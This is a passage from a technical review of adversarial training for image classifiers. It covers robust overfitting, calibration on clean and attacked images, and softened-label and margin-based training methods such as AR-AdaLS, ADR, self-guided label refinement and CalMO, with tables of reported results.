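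Robust overfitting also differs from the failure of one-step adversarial training, which can be detected by running a stronger attack on the training images. Robust overfitting occurs under the same attack used in training and can be detected only on held-out images.

### Why early stopping became standard

These results changed how researchers compared training methods by showing that early stopping accounted for most of the apparent progress since plain PGD training. The published TRADES result, which had seemed a clear advance over plain PGD training, came from a network saved soon after the first drop in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.0% at its best to 49.4%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point, reached 57.7%, compared with the 56.6% that the TRADES paper reported for the same architecture and 20-step attack.

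Choosing the stopping point by test accuracy leaks information from the test set, so Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and stopped when robust accuracy on those was highest. A ResNet-18 stopped this way reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, against 53.3% for the checkpoint that scored best on the test set itself. None of the usual remedies for overfitting beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Penalties on large weights gave 47.0% at most, mixup (training on blends of two images) 50.9%, and cutout (masking part of each image) 51.2%. Only adding 500,000 extra images, labelled by a standard classifier, clearly improved on early stopping alone, and only when combined with it (59.8%).

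The most robust checkpoint, which early stopping aims to select, often doesn't have the best clean accuracy. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training that early stopping and weight averaging only partly mitigate.

### Confidence on attacked images during training

Yu and colleagues tracked ECE through the adversarial training of a CIFAR-10 network. On clean images, the network remained better calibrated than one with standard training. On attacked images, its ECE rose steeply between the most robust checkpoint and the last one, from 0.18 to 0.43 under ten-step PGD and from 0.07 to 0.39 under Square, a random-search attack. The network never trained on Square, so the growing error is not limited to PGD.

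Their formula for ECE has the same adjustable exponent as Grabinski's, so the absolute values may not match 15-bin figures from other papers. A separate plot shows that mean confidence rises as training continues, for both correct and wrong predictions, on clean and on attacked test images. Because robust accuracy falls at the same time, the network must be moving towards overconfidence on attacked images. The rise in ECE alone would not establish this, because ECE has no sign and also rises with growing underconfidence. If the exponent is 1 and the network is overconfident throughout, ECE values of 0.18 and 0.43 at robust accuracies of about 51% and 41% correspond to mean confidences of about 0.69 and 0.84.

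Yu and colleagues' finding is consistent with that of Grabinski and colleagues, who found robust networks less confident in their mistakes than standard ones, because Yu and colleagues compared one network with its own earlier state. Many of the networks on public leaderboards are also probably early checkpoints, which would show little of the late rise in confidence.

### Adversarial certainty

Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, argue that this overconfidence is a potential cause of robust overfitting. They first made heatmaps showing how often a CIFAR-10 network assigns attacked images of each class to each of the ten classes, at its most robust checkpoint and at its last. At the last checkpoint, predictions on attacked training images concentrate on the correct class, while those on attacked test images are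 much more scattered. At the most robust checkpoint, the training and test heatmaps look much more alike.

The heatmaps show robust overfitting but give little information about confidence, although the authors interpret the concentration as overconfidence. The heatmaps count predicted labels and contain no softmax values, so a network that labels 95% of its attacked training images correctly produces the same heatmap whether its confidence is 0.5 or 0.99.

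Their second measure does use the network's outputs. Adversarial certainty is the variance of the logits on attacked images, averaged over a set S:

AC = (1/|S|) · Σ Var(F(x′)), with Var(u) = (1/K) · Σₖ (uₖ − ū)²

Here x′ is image x after an attack on the network under study, F(x′) is its vector of K logits, and ū is the mean of the logits. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, the variance is 0.67 and the confidence is 0.665. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the variance to 2.67 and the confidence to 0.867. But higher variance does not always mean higher confidence. Logits of 3, 3 and 0 have a variance of 2, three times that of 2, 1 and 0, but a confidence of only 0.49, because two classes tie for the top. Adversarial certainty also doesn't depend on whether the prediction is right, so it measures the spread of the logits rather than overconfidence. It was higher at the last checkpoint than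 at the most robust one.

To test their hypothesis, Zhang, Backes and Zhang lowered adversarial certainty directly. In each training iteration, their method first adjusts the weights to reduce adversarial certainty, then generates new attacks against the adjusted network and trains on them as usual. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for plain adversarial training with and without this extra step.

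| Dataset and network | Method | Best | Last | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Plain | 45.71% | 39.66% | 6.05 |
| | Lower certainty | 48.20% | 42.78% | 5.42 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | Plain | 51.94% | 45.84% | 6.10 |
| | Lower certainty | 53.33% | 49.75% | 3.58 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | Plain | 46.02% | 39.52% | 6.50 |
| | Lower certainty | 48.23% | 40.68% | 7.55 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34 | Plain | 49.50% | 41.71% | 7.79 |
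| | Lower certainty | 50.42% | 42.33% | 8.09 |

Robust accuracy improves in every row, usually by one to four points. The drop from the best checkpoint to the last shrinks substantially only for the larger CIFAR-10 network, and on SVHN it grows slightly. The method therefore makes networks more robust, but in most of these cases it does not stop them from overfitting. For the larger SVHN network, the gain at the best checkpoint was 14.5 points under 20-step PGD and only 0.9 under AutoAttack, so much of the gain under PGD was not robustness.

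### Cause, symptom or both

The causal claim is that, late in training, the network labels nearly all of its attacked training images correctly, so its loss can fall only if its confidence rises. Once it becomes certain about these images, attacks on them seldom come close to changing its predictions, and training stops supplying difficult cases. Attacks on test images still produce uncertain cases, and the network gets many of them wrong.

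There is good evidence that the network fits its training attacks and becomes highly confident on them. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks become highly confident on both the clean and the attacked version of the same training image, and calls this over-memorisation. It is harder to show that this confidence causes the loss of robustness, because memorising individual training images would raise confidence on them and harm performance on new ones even if the confidence itself did no damage.

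Zhang, Backes and Zhang support this step with a theorem about a linear classifier on artificial data. Under its conditions, a single update on less certain attacks gives better robustness. In the proof, however, adversarial certainty depends only on the classifier's accuracy on attacked data. Lower certainty there means that attacks succeed more often, so the theorem actually shows the benefit of training on stronger attacks.

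In one experiment, the last, overfitted checkpoint was trained for one more epoch with increasingly strong reductions in certainty. Robust test accuracy rose at first but declined once the step size passed 1.3, even though certainty kept falling, so lower certainty does not always help. Reducing confidence instead of logit variance also worked. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at the end of training was 41.5% for the plain method, 44.4% with reduced confidence and 45.6% with reduced variance.

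Two methods designed for other purposes also lowered adversarial certainty while improving robustness. One perturbs the network's weights during training, and the other penalises inconsistent outputs on altered copies of an image. Lower certainty may be part of how they work or a by-product of less memorisation. Explicitly reducing certainty as well raised the weight-perturbation method's final AutoAttack accuracy from 48.75% to 49.80%.

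Overconfidence on training attacks is probably both a symptom and a minor cause of robust overfitting. Lowering it improves robustness by a few points, which would not happen if it were only a symptom. Robust accuracy still declines late in training, so most of the loss must have another cause. Lowering confidence also changes which attacks the network trains on, and this may matter more than the change in confidence.

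### Rival explanations

*Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several explanations for robust overfitting, including the role of particular subsets of attacked examples and the dynamics of training, and none has displaced the others. According to one, the network overfits when it memorises examples with a high loss under attack. According to another, the damage comes from fitting examples whose loss is already low, and leaving some of these out of training helps. Tian and Mao (2023) note in *On Robust Overfitting* that these two explanations appear to conflict.

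The low-loss account is close to the one based on certainty, since a cross-entropy loss of 0.05 on an attacked image means that the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95. The conflicting accounts could describe different stages of the same process, because an example that starts with a high loss ends up with a low one after the network has memorised it.

Another explanation is that the training labels are at fault. An attack changes the image, but training keeps the original one-hot label, which may no longer describe the altered image well. Yu and colleagues compared adversarial training with ordinary training on data that includes wrong labels. In ordinary training on such data, a network first fits the correctly labelled images and later memorises the wrong labels, and the loss gradient grows during the second stage. They found the same growth in adversarial training after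 the learning rate dropped. This similarity suggests that the labels are wrong but does not prove it, and a person still sees the same object in an image altered by at most 8/255. If this explanation is right, it accounts for the overconfidence, because one-hot labels push confidence towards 1 even on images where it should be lower.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) looks instead at what the network learns. Some classes share features, as cars and trucks share wheels. A wheel helps to rule out the eight other CIFAR-10 classes, but it also raises the logit for "truck" when the picture shows a car. This adds slightly to the loss, which does not matter early in training. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have.

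To measure this, Wei and colleagues calculate how much each feature contributes to the logit of the correct class on attacked images, average the contributions within each class, and add up the positive cosine similarities between classes. The total was 16.7 after ten epochs (36.9% robust accuracy), 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint (47.8%) and 9.0 at the end (42.5%). The last checkpoint is more robust than the one after ten epochs although it shares fewer features, so shared features cannot be the only factor in robustness. At ε = 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, the total hardly changed between the best and the last checkpoint. The account may also explain the rising confidence, though Wei and colleagues do not test this. When the network stops using wheels as a feature, the logit for "truck" falls on pictures of cars, and the softmax gives more probability to "car".

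Because PGD depends on the current weights, the distribution of attacked images changes throughout training. Tian and Mao saved checkpoints during training and used each one to attack the training and test images. For each checkpoint, they then trained a new network from scratch on the attacked training images, using ordinary training, and tested it on the attacked test images. On CIFAR-10, the new network's test error rose from 3.6% for the 80th checkpoint to 23.89% for the 120th, as robust overfitting set in. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, there was no robust overfitting and the error stayed low. They also found that the perturbations became smaller late in training while their directions spread out.

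The new networks start from random weights, so they do not inherit the old network's confidence, which suggests that the attacks alone make learning harder. Tian and Mao's assumption that the attacked training and test images come from one distribution is doubtful, because the network used to generate the attacks had trained on the training images but had never seen the test images. Attacks on memorised images may differ from attacks on new ones, and this difference may partly explain the rising error. If so, the experiment supports Zhang, Backes and Zhang's claim that training and test attacks become increasingly different, but it does not show that confidence is the reason.

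### Why one temperature is not enough

Adversarially trained networks are often underconfident on clean images and, especially after long training, overconfident on attacked ones. Suppose a ten-class network labels 85% of clean images correctly with a confidence of 0.70, and 45% of attacked images with a confidence of 0.60. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that it gives the nine losing classes equal logits. If the top logit leads them by g, the confidence at temperature T is

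1 / (1 + 9 · exp(−g/T))

The lead is then 3.04 on clean images and 2.60 on attacked ones. The table compares the effects of the temperature that calibrates clean images, no scaling, and the temperature that calibrates attacked images.

| T | Confidence, clean | Error, clean | Confidence, attacked | Error, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
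| 1.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

Temperature is usually fitted on clean validation images, which doubles the calibration error on attacked images. No temperature gives a low error on both clean and attacked images. Accuracy differs by 0.40 between the two, but confidence differs by at most about 0.10 at any temperature, so the two calibration errors always add up to at least about 0.30.

More flexible corrections have the same weakness if they use only the confidence. When the network gives a clean and an attacked image the same confidence of 0.65, any such correction returns the same value for both, although predictions on clean images are right almost twice as often. A correction that works for both needs other information about whether the input has been attacked.

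Fitting the temperature on a mixture of clean and attacked images can hide miscalibration. With equal numbers of each, the unscaled network's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, but they differ by 0.15 on each half, in opposite directions. The best temperature rises from 0.77 when all the images are clean to 1.30 when all are attacked.

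## Label smoothing and other softened labels

Softened labels are the most direct remedy for confidence that keeps growing during training, because with them the loss no longer keeps falling as confidence approaches 1. Label smoothing spreads a share α of the label evenly over all K classes:

sₖ = (1 − α) · yₖ + α/K

Here yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the true class gets 0.91 and each of the other nine gets 0.01.

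### How smoothing caps confidence

The cross-entropy is lowest when the softmax probabilities equal the label, which happens when the logit of the true class exceeds each of the others by ln(0.91/0.01) = ln 91 ≈ 4.51. The table gives the loss on one image for several sizes of this gap, assuming the nine wrong classes have equal logits.

| Logit gap | Confidence | Loss, one-hot label | Loss, smoothed label |
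|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.691 | 0.370 | 0.640 |
| 4.51 | 0.910 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.978 | 0.022 | 0.562 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.723 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0.900 |

With the one-hot label, a larger gap always lowers the loss, though by less and less. With the smoothed label, the loss rises again once the gap exceeds 4.51. A little algebra shows why. If z_y is the logit of the true class and z̄ the mean of all logits, then

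smoothed loss = one-hot loss + α · (z_y − z̄)

In the table, the added term is 0.09 times the gap, so it grows steadily with the gap, while the one-hot loss is already close to zero. *MaxSup* (2025) also splits the smoothed loss into ordinary cross-entropy and a regularising term, and *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) describes smoothing as a soft penalty on the distances between logits.

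Label smoothing caps confidence at the same level for every image, regardless of the network's accuracy. If confidence on test images settled at 0.91, a network with 91% accuracy would be calibrated, but one with 95% accuracy would be underconfident. A better method would soften labels more where the network makes more mistakes.

### Easily attacked images are the worst calibrated

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, found a way to identify such images in networks with standard training. They attacked each clean test image with the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, and recorded its ℓ2 length. They then sorted the images by this length into ten groups of equal size and calculated accuracy, mean confidence and ECE for each. The networks were a ResNet-29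 for CIFAR-10 (91.4% accuracy), a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-100 (79.2%) and a ResNet-101 for ImageNet (77.7%).

On all three datasets, accuracy and confidence both rose with the distance, and confidence exceeded accuracy in every group. ECE was generally highest for the images that were easiest to attack and close to zero for the hardest. On ImageNet, however, the group easiest to attack was relatively well calibrated, which Qin and colleagues suggest may be due to the larger training set and weaker overfitting. They plot the ECE of each group but do not list the values. Predictions on easily attacked images also varied more between networks that differed only in their random initialisation.

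Part of this pattern is to be expected. Misclassified images often lie near a decision boundary, so the groups with the shortest distances contain most of the errors. A network that is highly confident almost everywhere will therefore be most overconfident in those groups. The experiment shows that attack distance can identify the images on which a standard network is overconfident, but not that vulnerability to attack causes miscalibration. Because it compares images within one network, it also does not imply that a more robust network is better calibrated overall.

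### Smoothing by attack distance

Qin and colleagues used this result to set a separate smoothing level for each group. Their method, AR-AdaLS (Adversarial Robustness based Adaptive Label Smoothing), works as follows:

1. Measure the attack distance of every training and validation image, and divide each set into ten groups by distance.
2. Start with one-hot labels in every group.
3. Train for one epoch on the clean images with the current labels.
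4. For each group r, measure confidence and accuracy on the validation images, and update the label value pᵣ of the true class: pᵣ ← pᵣ − η · (confᵣ − accᵣ).
5. Keep pᵣ between 1/K and 1, divide the remainder evenly among the other classes, and return to step 3.

If a validation group has a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.70, and the step size η is 0.005, the method lowers the true-class label of the matching training group by 0.001 after that epoch. The labels stop changing when confidence equals accuracy. The method cannot group training images by confidence, because the network is almost 100% confident on nearly all of them.

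Measuring distances takes a lot of computation. The faster version attacks an ordinary network of the same architecture once, before training. The more precise version repeats the attacks during training, for example after epochs 65 and 130 on CIFAR.

The table gives ECE in percent. The clean results use WideResNet-28-10 networks and the more precise version of the method. The corrupted results are averages over test images with added noise, blur, weather effects and similar distortions. They use the version that needs less computation, with a ResNet-29 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-101 on ImageNet.

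| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 2.49 | 6.11 | 16.7 | 10.7 |
| Label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 1.23 | 2.65 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
| AR-AdaLS, ten groups | 0.64 | 2.27 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Ensemble of one-hot networks | 0.90 | 2.21 | 6.5 | 4.2 |

Smoothing of any kind gives most of the improvement on clean images. Grouping by distance helps more on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where it cuts the calibration error of adaptive smoothing by a third. Accuracy hardly changes. Plain label smoothing is best calibrated at a level of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on CIFAR-100, where the networks make several times as many mistakes.

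On clean CIFAR-100 images, mixup had a lower ECE (1.69%) than AR-AdaLS. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the version of AR-AdaLS that needs less computation had an ECE of 14.2%, slightly worse than temperature scaling at 14.0%, while the more precise version had 13.2%.

AR-AdaLS can be combined with an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks. The networks disagree on some images, so averaging lowers confidence and makes an ensemble of well-calibrated networks underconfident. Qin and colleagues solved this by updating the labels according to the calibration of the averaged output, which reduced the ECE to 4.4% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 4.0% on corrupted ImageNet images.

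AR-AdaLS uses attacks only to sort images. Its networks train on clean images, so the method is not a defence against adversarial examples.

### Softened labels in adversarial training

In adversarial training, softened labels are also meant to reduce robust overfitting. Yu and colleagues argue that one-hot labels no longer fit images that an attack has altered. If so, less certain labels should leave the network with less to memorise. Softer labels can come from knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns from the outputs of a teacher network. Wei and colleagues describe the usual loss as a weighted sum of the cross-entropy with the one-hot label and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of teacher and student.

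Distillation and label smoothing differ mainly in where the softened label comes from. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves that, for a fixed teacher and a fixed attacked image, minimising the divergence from the teacher's output is the same as ordinary adversarial training with that output as the label. The two losses differ by a constant, so they have the same gradient with respect to the student's logits, which is the student's probabilities minus the teacher's.

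Plain label smoothing is the simplest way to soften labels. Yu and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a smoothing level of 0.2. Robust accuracy at the best checkpoint rose by 3.0 points under 20-step PGD but by only 0.7 under AutoAttack, so some of the PGD gain probably comes from smoothing hindering the attack without making the model more robust.

The effect of label smoothing also depends on the attack budget used in training. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with different budgets and tested them all against PGD with ε = 0.03. Smoothing raised robust accuracy from 47.6% to 52.3% for a training budget of 0.03, but lowered it from 42.6% to 36.2% for a budget of 0.1.

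Another weakness of plain smoothing is that it treats all wrong classes alike, so a picture of a car gets the same label value for "truck" as for "frog". *Label Smoothing++* (Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li, 2025) addresses this in standard training by fixing the label value of the true class and letting the network learn how to divide the rest. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) softens labels more for some classes than for others, to make robustness more equal across classes.

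### Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification

Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, take the softened labels from the network itself, so the method (ADR) needs no separate teacher. The teacher is a moving average of the student's weights. After every training step,

θ_teacher ← γ · θ_teacher + (1 − γ) · θ_student, with γ = 0.995

The teacher classifies the clean image x, and its logits f(x) are divided by a temperature τ before the softmax:

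P_teacher = softmax(f(x) / τ)

The method then mixes this output with the one-hot label y:

P = λᵢ · P_teacher + (1 − λᵢ) · y

Both the attack and the weight update use P in place of the one-hot label. On CIFAR-10, the schedule lowers τ from 2.5 to 2 and raises λ, the general mixing weight, from 0.7 to 0.95 over 200 epochs. Early labels are therefore closer to one-hot, and the teacher's part of them is flatter. The teacher gets more weight as it improves.

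The weight λᵢ for an image equals λ if the teacher predicts the correct class. Otherwise, it equals λ minus the difference between the teacher's probabilities for the predicted class and the true class. For example, suppose λ is 0.95 and the teacher gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.5 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat" and 0.025 for each of the other eight classes. The weight drops to 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75, and the label becomes 0.475 for "cat" and 0.375 for "dog". The correct class always has the highest value, but the label still shows that the image resembles a dog.

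Wu and colleagues found the largest improvements in plain adversarial training. The table compares the ADR results with those of Yu and colleagues, whose method is described below. All values are AutoAttack accuracies for CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s, but the one-hot baselines differ because each group trained its own.

| Work | Labels | Best | Last | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One-hot | 48.81% | 43.19% | 5.62 |
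| | ADR | 50.38% | 47.18% | 3.20 |
| Yu and colleagues | One-hot | 47.7% | 40.2% | 7.5 |
| | Label smoothing | 48.4% | 44.6% | 3.8 |
| | Temporal ensembling | 50.6% | 49.6% | 1.0 |
| | Self-guided refinement | 51.2% | 50.2% | 1.0 |

ADR helps less when training already includes other stabilising methods. With weight averaging and weight perturbation, the same network reached 50.72% without ADR and 51.18% with it. On CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues compare 28.50% accuracy for ADR with 25.65% to 26.70% for three distillation methods that use a separate teacher, but they combined ADR with weight averaging and weight perturbation to get that result. ADR alone reached 26.87%, about the same as the best of the three.

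The evidence on calibration is weaker. Wu and colleagues call robust networks well calibrated because they are less confident when they are likely to be wrong, a claim about confidence on wrong predictions. They support it with histograms of output entropy and do not report ECE. In these histograms, a standard CIFAR-10 network often has low entropy even when it is wrong, while an adversarially trained one has higher entropy on its mistakes and similar outputs for clean and attacked images. A network trained with ADR shows the same pattern, with higher entropy overall.

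High entropy is weak evidence about calibration unless accuracy is also known. At their best checkpoints, the networks with and without ADR are almost equally accurate on clean images (82.41% and 82.52%). Adversarially trained networks are usually underconfident on clean images. If the network without ADR is underconfident and ADR lowers confidence further, ADR increases the calibration error.

The temperature is another reason to expect this. Dividing the teacher's logits by 2 flattens its output, the student learns from the flattened output, and the next teacher is an average that includes the new student. If the student fits its labels exactly, teacher and student give the same output, and the nine wrong classes have equal probabilities, then the label and the output agree at a confidence of 0.44 with the initial settings for CIFAR-10 and 0.18 with the final ones. Real networks need not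 get that low, because the student trains on attacked images while the teacher sees clean ones, on which its output is usually sharper. The calculation therefore indicates only the direction of the effect.

### Self-guided label refinement

Yu and colleagues also use the network's own predictions, but average the outputs over time instead of the weights. Their method, self-guided label refinement, first mixes the current outputs on the clean image x and the attacked image x′:

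f̃ = λ · f(x) + (1 − λ) · f(x′)

It then updates a running average p̃ of these mixtures and combines it with the one-hot label:

p̃ₜ = α · p̃ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) · f̃

y = r · p̃ₜ + (1 − r) · y_hard

Because confidence rises late in training, Yu and colleagues argue that the network's earlier predictions make better labels.

Accuracy depends heavily on the amount of softening, r. Without temperature scaling of the labels, robust accuracy was 43.7% at r = 0, 54.9% at r = 0.2 and 48.3% at r = 0.8. Clean accuracy had also fallen to 69.1% at r = 0.8. With a suitable r, the method almost removed robust overfitting, as the previous table shows. On CIFAR-100, it raised AutoAttack accuracy at the last checkpoint from 18.1% to 26.7%.

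In another experiment, Yu and colleagues replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. With one-hot labels, the network eventually reached almost 100% training accuracy, so it had memorised the wrong labels. With refined labels, training accuracy levelled off near the share of labels left intact. This supports the view that softened labels work by limiting memorisation, though the wrong labels here are much further from the truth than one-hot labels for slightly altered images.

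Yu and colleagues also measured ECE on attacked images with refined labels. The table sets the results beside the one-hot values already given for the most robust checkpoint and the last:

| Labels | PGD, best | PGD, last | Square, best | Square, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Self-guided refinement | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Refined labels prevent the steep rise late in training, but at the best checkpoint they almost triple the ECE under Square. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the pattern suggests that the network trained with refined labels is underconfident. Square is usually a weaker attack than PGD, so accuracy should be higher under Square. Higher accuracy lowers the ECE of an overconfident network, and with one-hot labels ECE is lower under Square than under PGD. With refined labels it is higher, as it would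 be if the network were already underconfident. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the network is still not well calibrated.

### Too much confidence on attacked images, too little on clean ones

Softened labels can repair calibration on attacked images while making it worse on clean ones. In the earlier example of clean underconfidence, the best single confidence for attacked images was the share a of them that the network labelled correctly. With smoothing, it becomes

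(1 − α) · a + α/K

For that network, the best confidence drops from 0.53 to 0.487 with α = 0.1, and to 0.444 with α = 0.2. Because the output changes little near each image, confidence on clean images also falls, although it was already too low.

After long training, a is close to 1 on the training images, and one-hot labels drive confidence towards 1. Smoothing with α = 0.1 lowers this limit to 0.91. This reduces overconfidence on attacked test images, but 0.91 is still far above the accuracy there, which is about 40% to 50%. Softened labels therefore reduce the overconfidence that comes from memorisation, but add to underconfidence when the network has memorised little.

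*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) finds that underconfident teacher labels stabilise the student's training, whereas very confident ones tend to go with overfitting. High-entropy labels may therefore help robustness even if they hurt calibration by leaving the student underconfident. Wei and colleagues note that there is no unified account of how softened labels both raise peak robustness and reduce robust overfitting.

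Qin and colleagues' later method, AutoLabel, sets the amount of softening by measuring the direction of the error. It sorts attacked images into ten groups by the size of the attack budget. After each epoch, it changes the true-class label value of each group according to

p ← p − η · ECE · sign(conf − acc)

where ECE, confidence and accuracy come from validation images attacked with the same budget. If the network is underconfident on a group, the label becomes sharper instead of softer. The labels can also never fall below the accuracy on the group. Labels that fade to uniform with distance, as in confidence-calibrated adversarial training, follow a fixed formula instead.

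Qin and colleagues measured ECE, in percent, on clean and corrupted data for networks trained against attacks of at most ε = 0.01 (about 2.6/255).

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.6 | 15.8 | 6.1 | 17.6 |
| Adversarial, one-hot labels | 3.7 | 10.5 | 8.0 | 13.5 |
| Adversarial, label smoothing | 2.1 | 7.9 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
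| Adversarial, AutoLabel | 2.0 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 6.2 |

Here label smoothing improves calibration on clean images. Smoothing lowers confidence, so the network trained with one-hot labels was probably overconfident on these images, unlike most of the robust networks on RobustBench. With such a small perturbation budget, the CIFAR-10 network keeps a clean accuracy of 93.6%, and its attacked training images are probably easy enough to fit with high confidence. The results are therefore weak evidence about networks trained at the usual 8/255.

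The four methods also differ in what their developers measured:

| Method | Training images | ECE, clean | ECE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-AdaLS | Clean | Yes | No |
| AutoLabel | Attacked, ε up to 0.01 | Yes | No |
| ADR | Attacked, ε = 8/255 | No | No |
| Self-guided refinement | Attacked, ε = 8/255 | Only with one-hot labels | Yes |

None of these papers reports ECE on both clean and attacked test images for the same network trained with softened labels. The claim that softening deepens underconfidence on clean images at the usual perturbation budget is therefore an inference from the loss, the entropy histograms and the Square results. Testing it would take little extra work, since the networks already exist and only the signed calibration error on each kind of image remains to be measured.

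## Training objectives that target calibration and robustness together

Another group of methods keeps the one-hot label and adds terms to the loss that act on the network's confidence. *Towards Trustworthy Predictions from Deep Neural Networks with Fast Adversarial Calibration* (Tomani and Buettner, 2021) is an early example. It combines a term that encourages high entropy with an adversarial calibration term, which, as its name indicates, uses adversarial perturbations to improve calibration. The goal was calibration on test data that has drifted from the training distribution. They report well-calibrated predictions under many kinds of drift, on several types of data including sequences. Three later objectives also deal with small input perturbations, but their evaluations used very different measurements.

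### A bound on calibration error

Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, derive their objective from an upper bound on ECE. The bound uses the margin, which is the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit:

m(x, y) = z_y − max over j ≠ y of zⱼ

The margin is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The robust margin m_ε is the smallest margin at any point within ε of the image. For K classes, the bound is

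ECE ≤ (K − 1) · E[exp(−m_ε(x, y))]

The proof has four steps:

1. By the bound derived earlier, ECE is at most the mean absolute difference between confidence and correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong).
2. For a right prediction, this difference is 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class. For a wrong prediction, it is the confidence. That is also at most 1 − p_y, because the predicted class is one of the classes that share the remaining probability.
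3. Let S be the sum of exp(zⱼ − z_y) over the wrong classes. The softmax formula gives 1 − p_y = S/(1 + S), which is at most S. Each of the K − 1 terms in S is at most exp(−m), so S ≤ (K − 1) · exp(−m).
4. The robust margin is never larger than the clean one, so replacing m with m_ε can only increase the right-hand side.

On clean images, the last step only loosens the bound, so this argument does not link clean ECE to robustness. The robust margin matters on attacked images because the margin at any point the attacker can reach is at least m_ε, so the same quantity bounds ECE under every attack within the budget.

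The ordinary cross-entropy loss on one image, however, is −ln p_y = ln(1 + S), which always lies between S/(1 + S) and S. The mean cross-entropy is therefore also an upper bound on ECE and is never larger than the margin-based bound, so the inequality alone does not justify adding anything to cross-entropy.

The table applies the bound to three hypothetical ten-class networks. For simplicity, the top logit exceeds each of the other nine by the same amount, and ECE and margins are for the same images. The third network is the earlier example with 53% accuracy under attack, and its confidence is 0.53 on every image.

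| Network | Margins | ECE | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right and confident | 8 on every image | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Confident, with 1% errors | 8 on 99%, −5 on 1% | 0.006 | 13.4 |
| Robust, under attack | 2.3 on 53%, −2.3 on 47% | 0 | 43.4 |

The bound is accurate for the first network but useless for the other two, where it exceeds 1, the maximum possible ECE. The third network has the worst bound even though it is perfectly calibrated. Every image that an attack can cause a network to misclassify has a robust margin of zero or less and adds at least 1 to the average, so the bound is at least K − 1 times the robust error. With ten classes, it exceeds 1 as soon as the robust error is above 11%. The best of the seven CIFAR-10 networks compared earlier has a robust error of 29%, so the bound exceeds 1 for all seven. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can exceed 1 and is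 loose for models that are confidently wrong.

The margin m is more informative on training images that the network has already fitted. If every prediction is right, ECE is the mean of 1 minus the confidence. Morosini and colleagues prove that, with K classes, this lies between 1/K times and K − 1 times the mean of exp(−m). They also use the mean of exp(−m) to bound the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature with respect to the weights. Their measurements on a small network are consistent with this, as training ECE and sharpness rose and fell together (correlations of 0.63 to 0.92 for five optimisers). On test images the correlation was 0.96 or more for three of the optimisers, but 0.15 for AdamW and −0.10 for Muon, which makes the different directions of each weight update similar in size.

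### The CalMO loss

The resulting objective, CalMO, has three terms:

L = CE(p(x), y) + λᵣ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) + λₛ · ‖∇ₓ m(x, y)‖²

The cross-entropy (CE) and Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) terms together are essentially the TRADES loss, where x′ is the attacked version of x, except that the attack maximises the cross-entropy instead of the divergence. The last term penalises the gradient of the margin with respect to the image, because a small perturbation cannot greatly reduce a margin that changes slowly. Morosini and colleagues argue that margins that are large only at the training images are fragile, whereas large robust margins carry over to nearby test images.

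The weights, λᵣ = 0.5 and λₛ = 0.01, were not tuned. The divergence term is half as strong as in the weaker of the two TRADES settings described earlier. The attack is also mild, since it takes three steps of 2/255 from the clean image and so can move a pixel by at most 6/255, below the nominal budget of 8/255.

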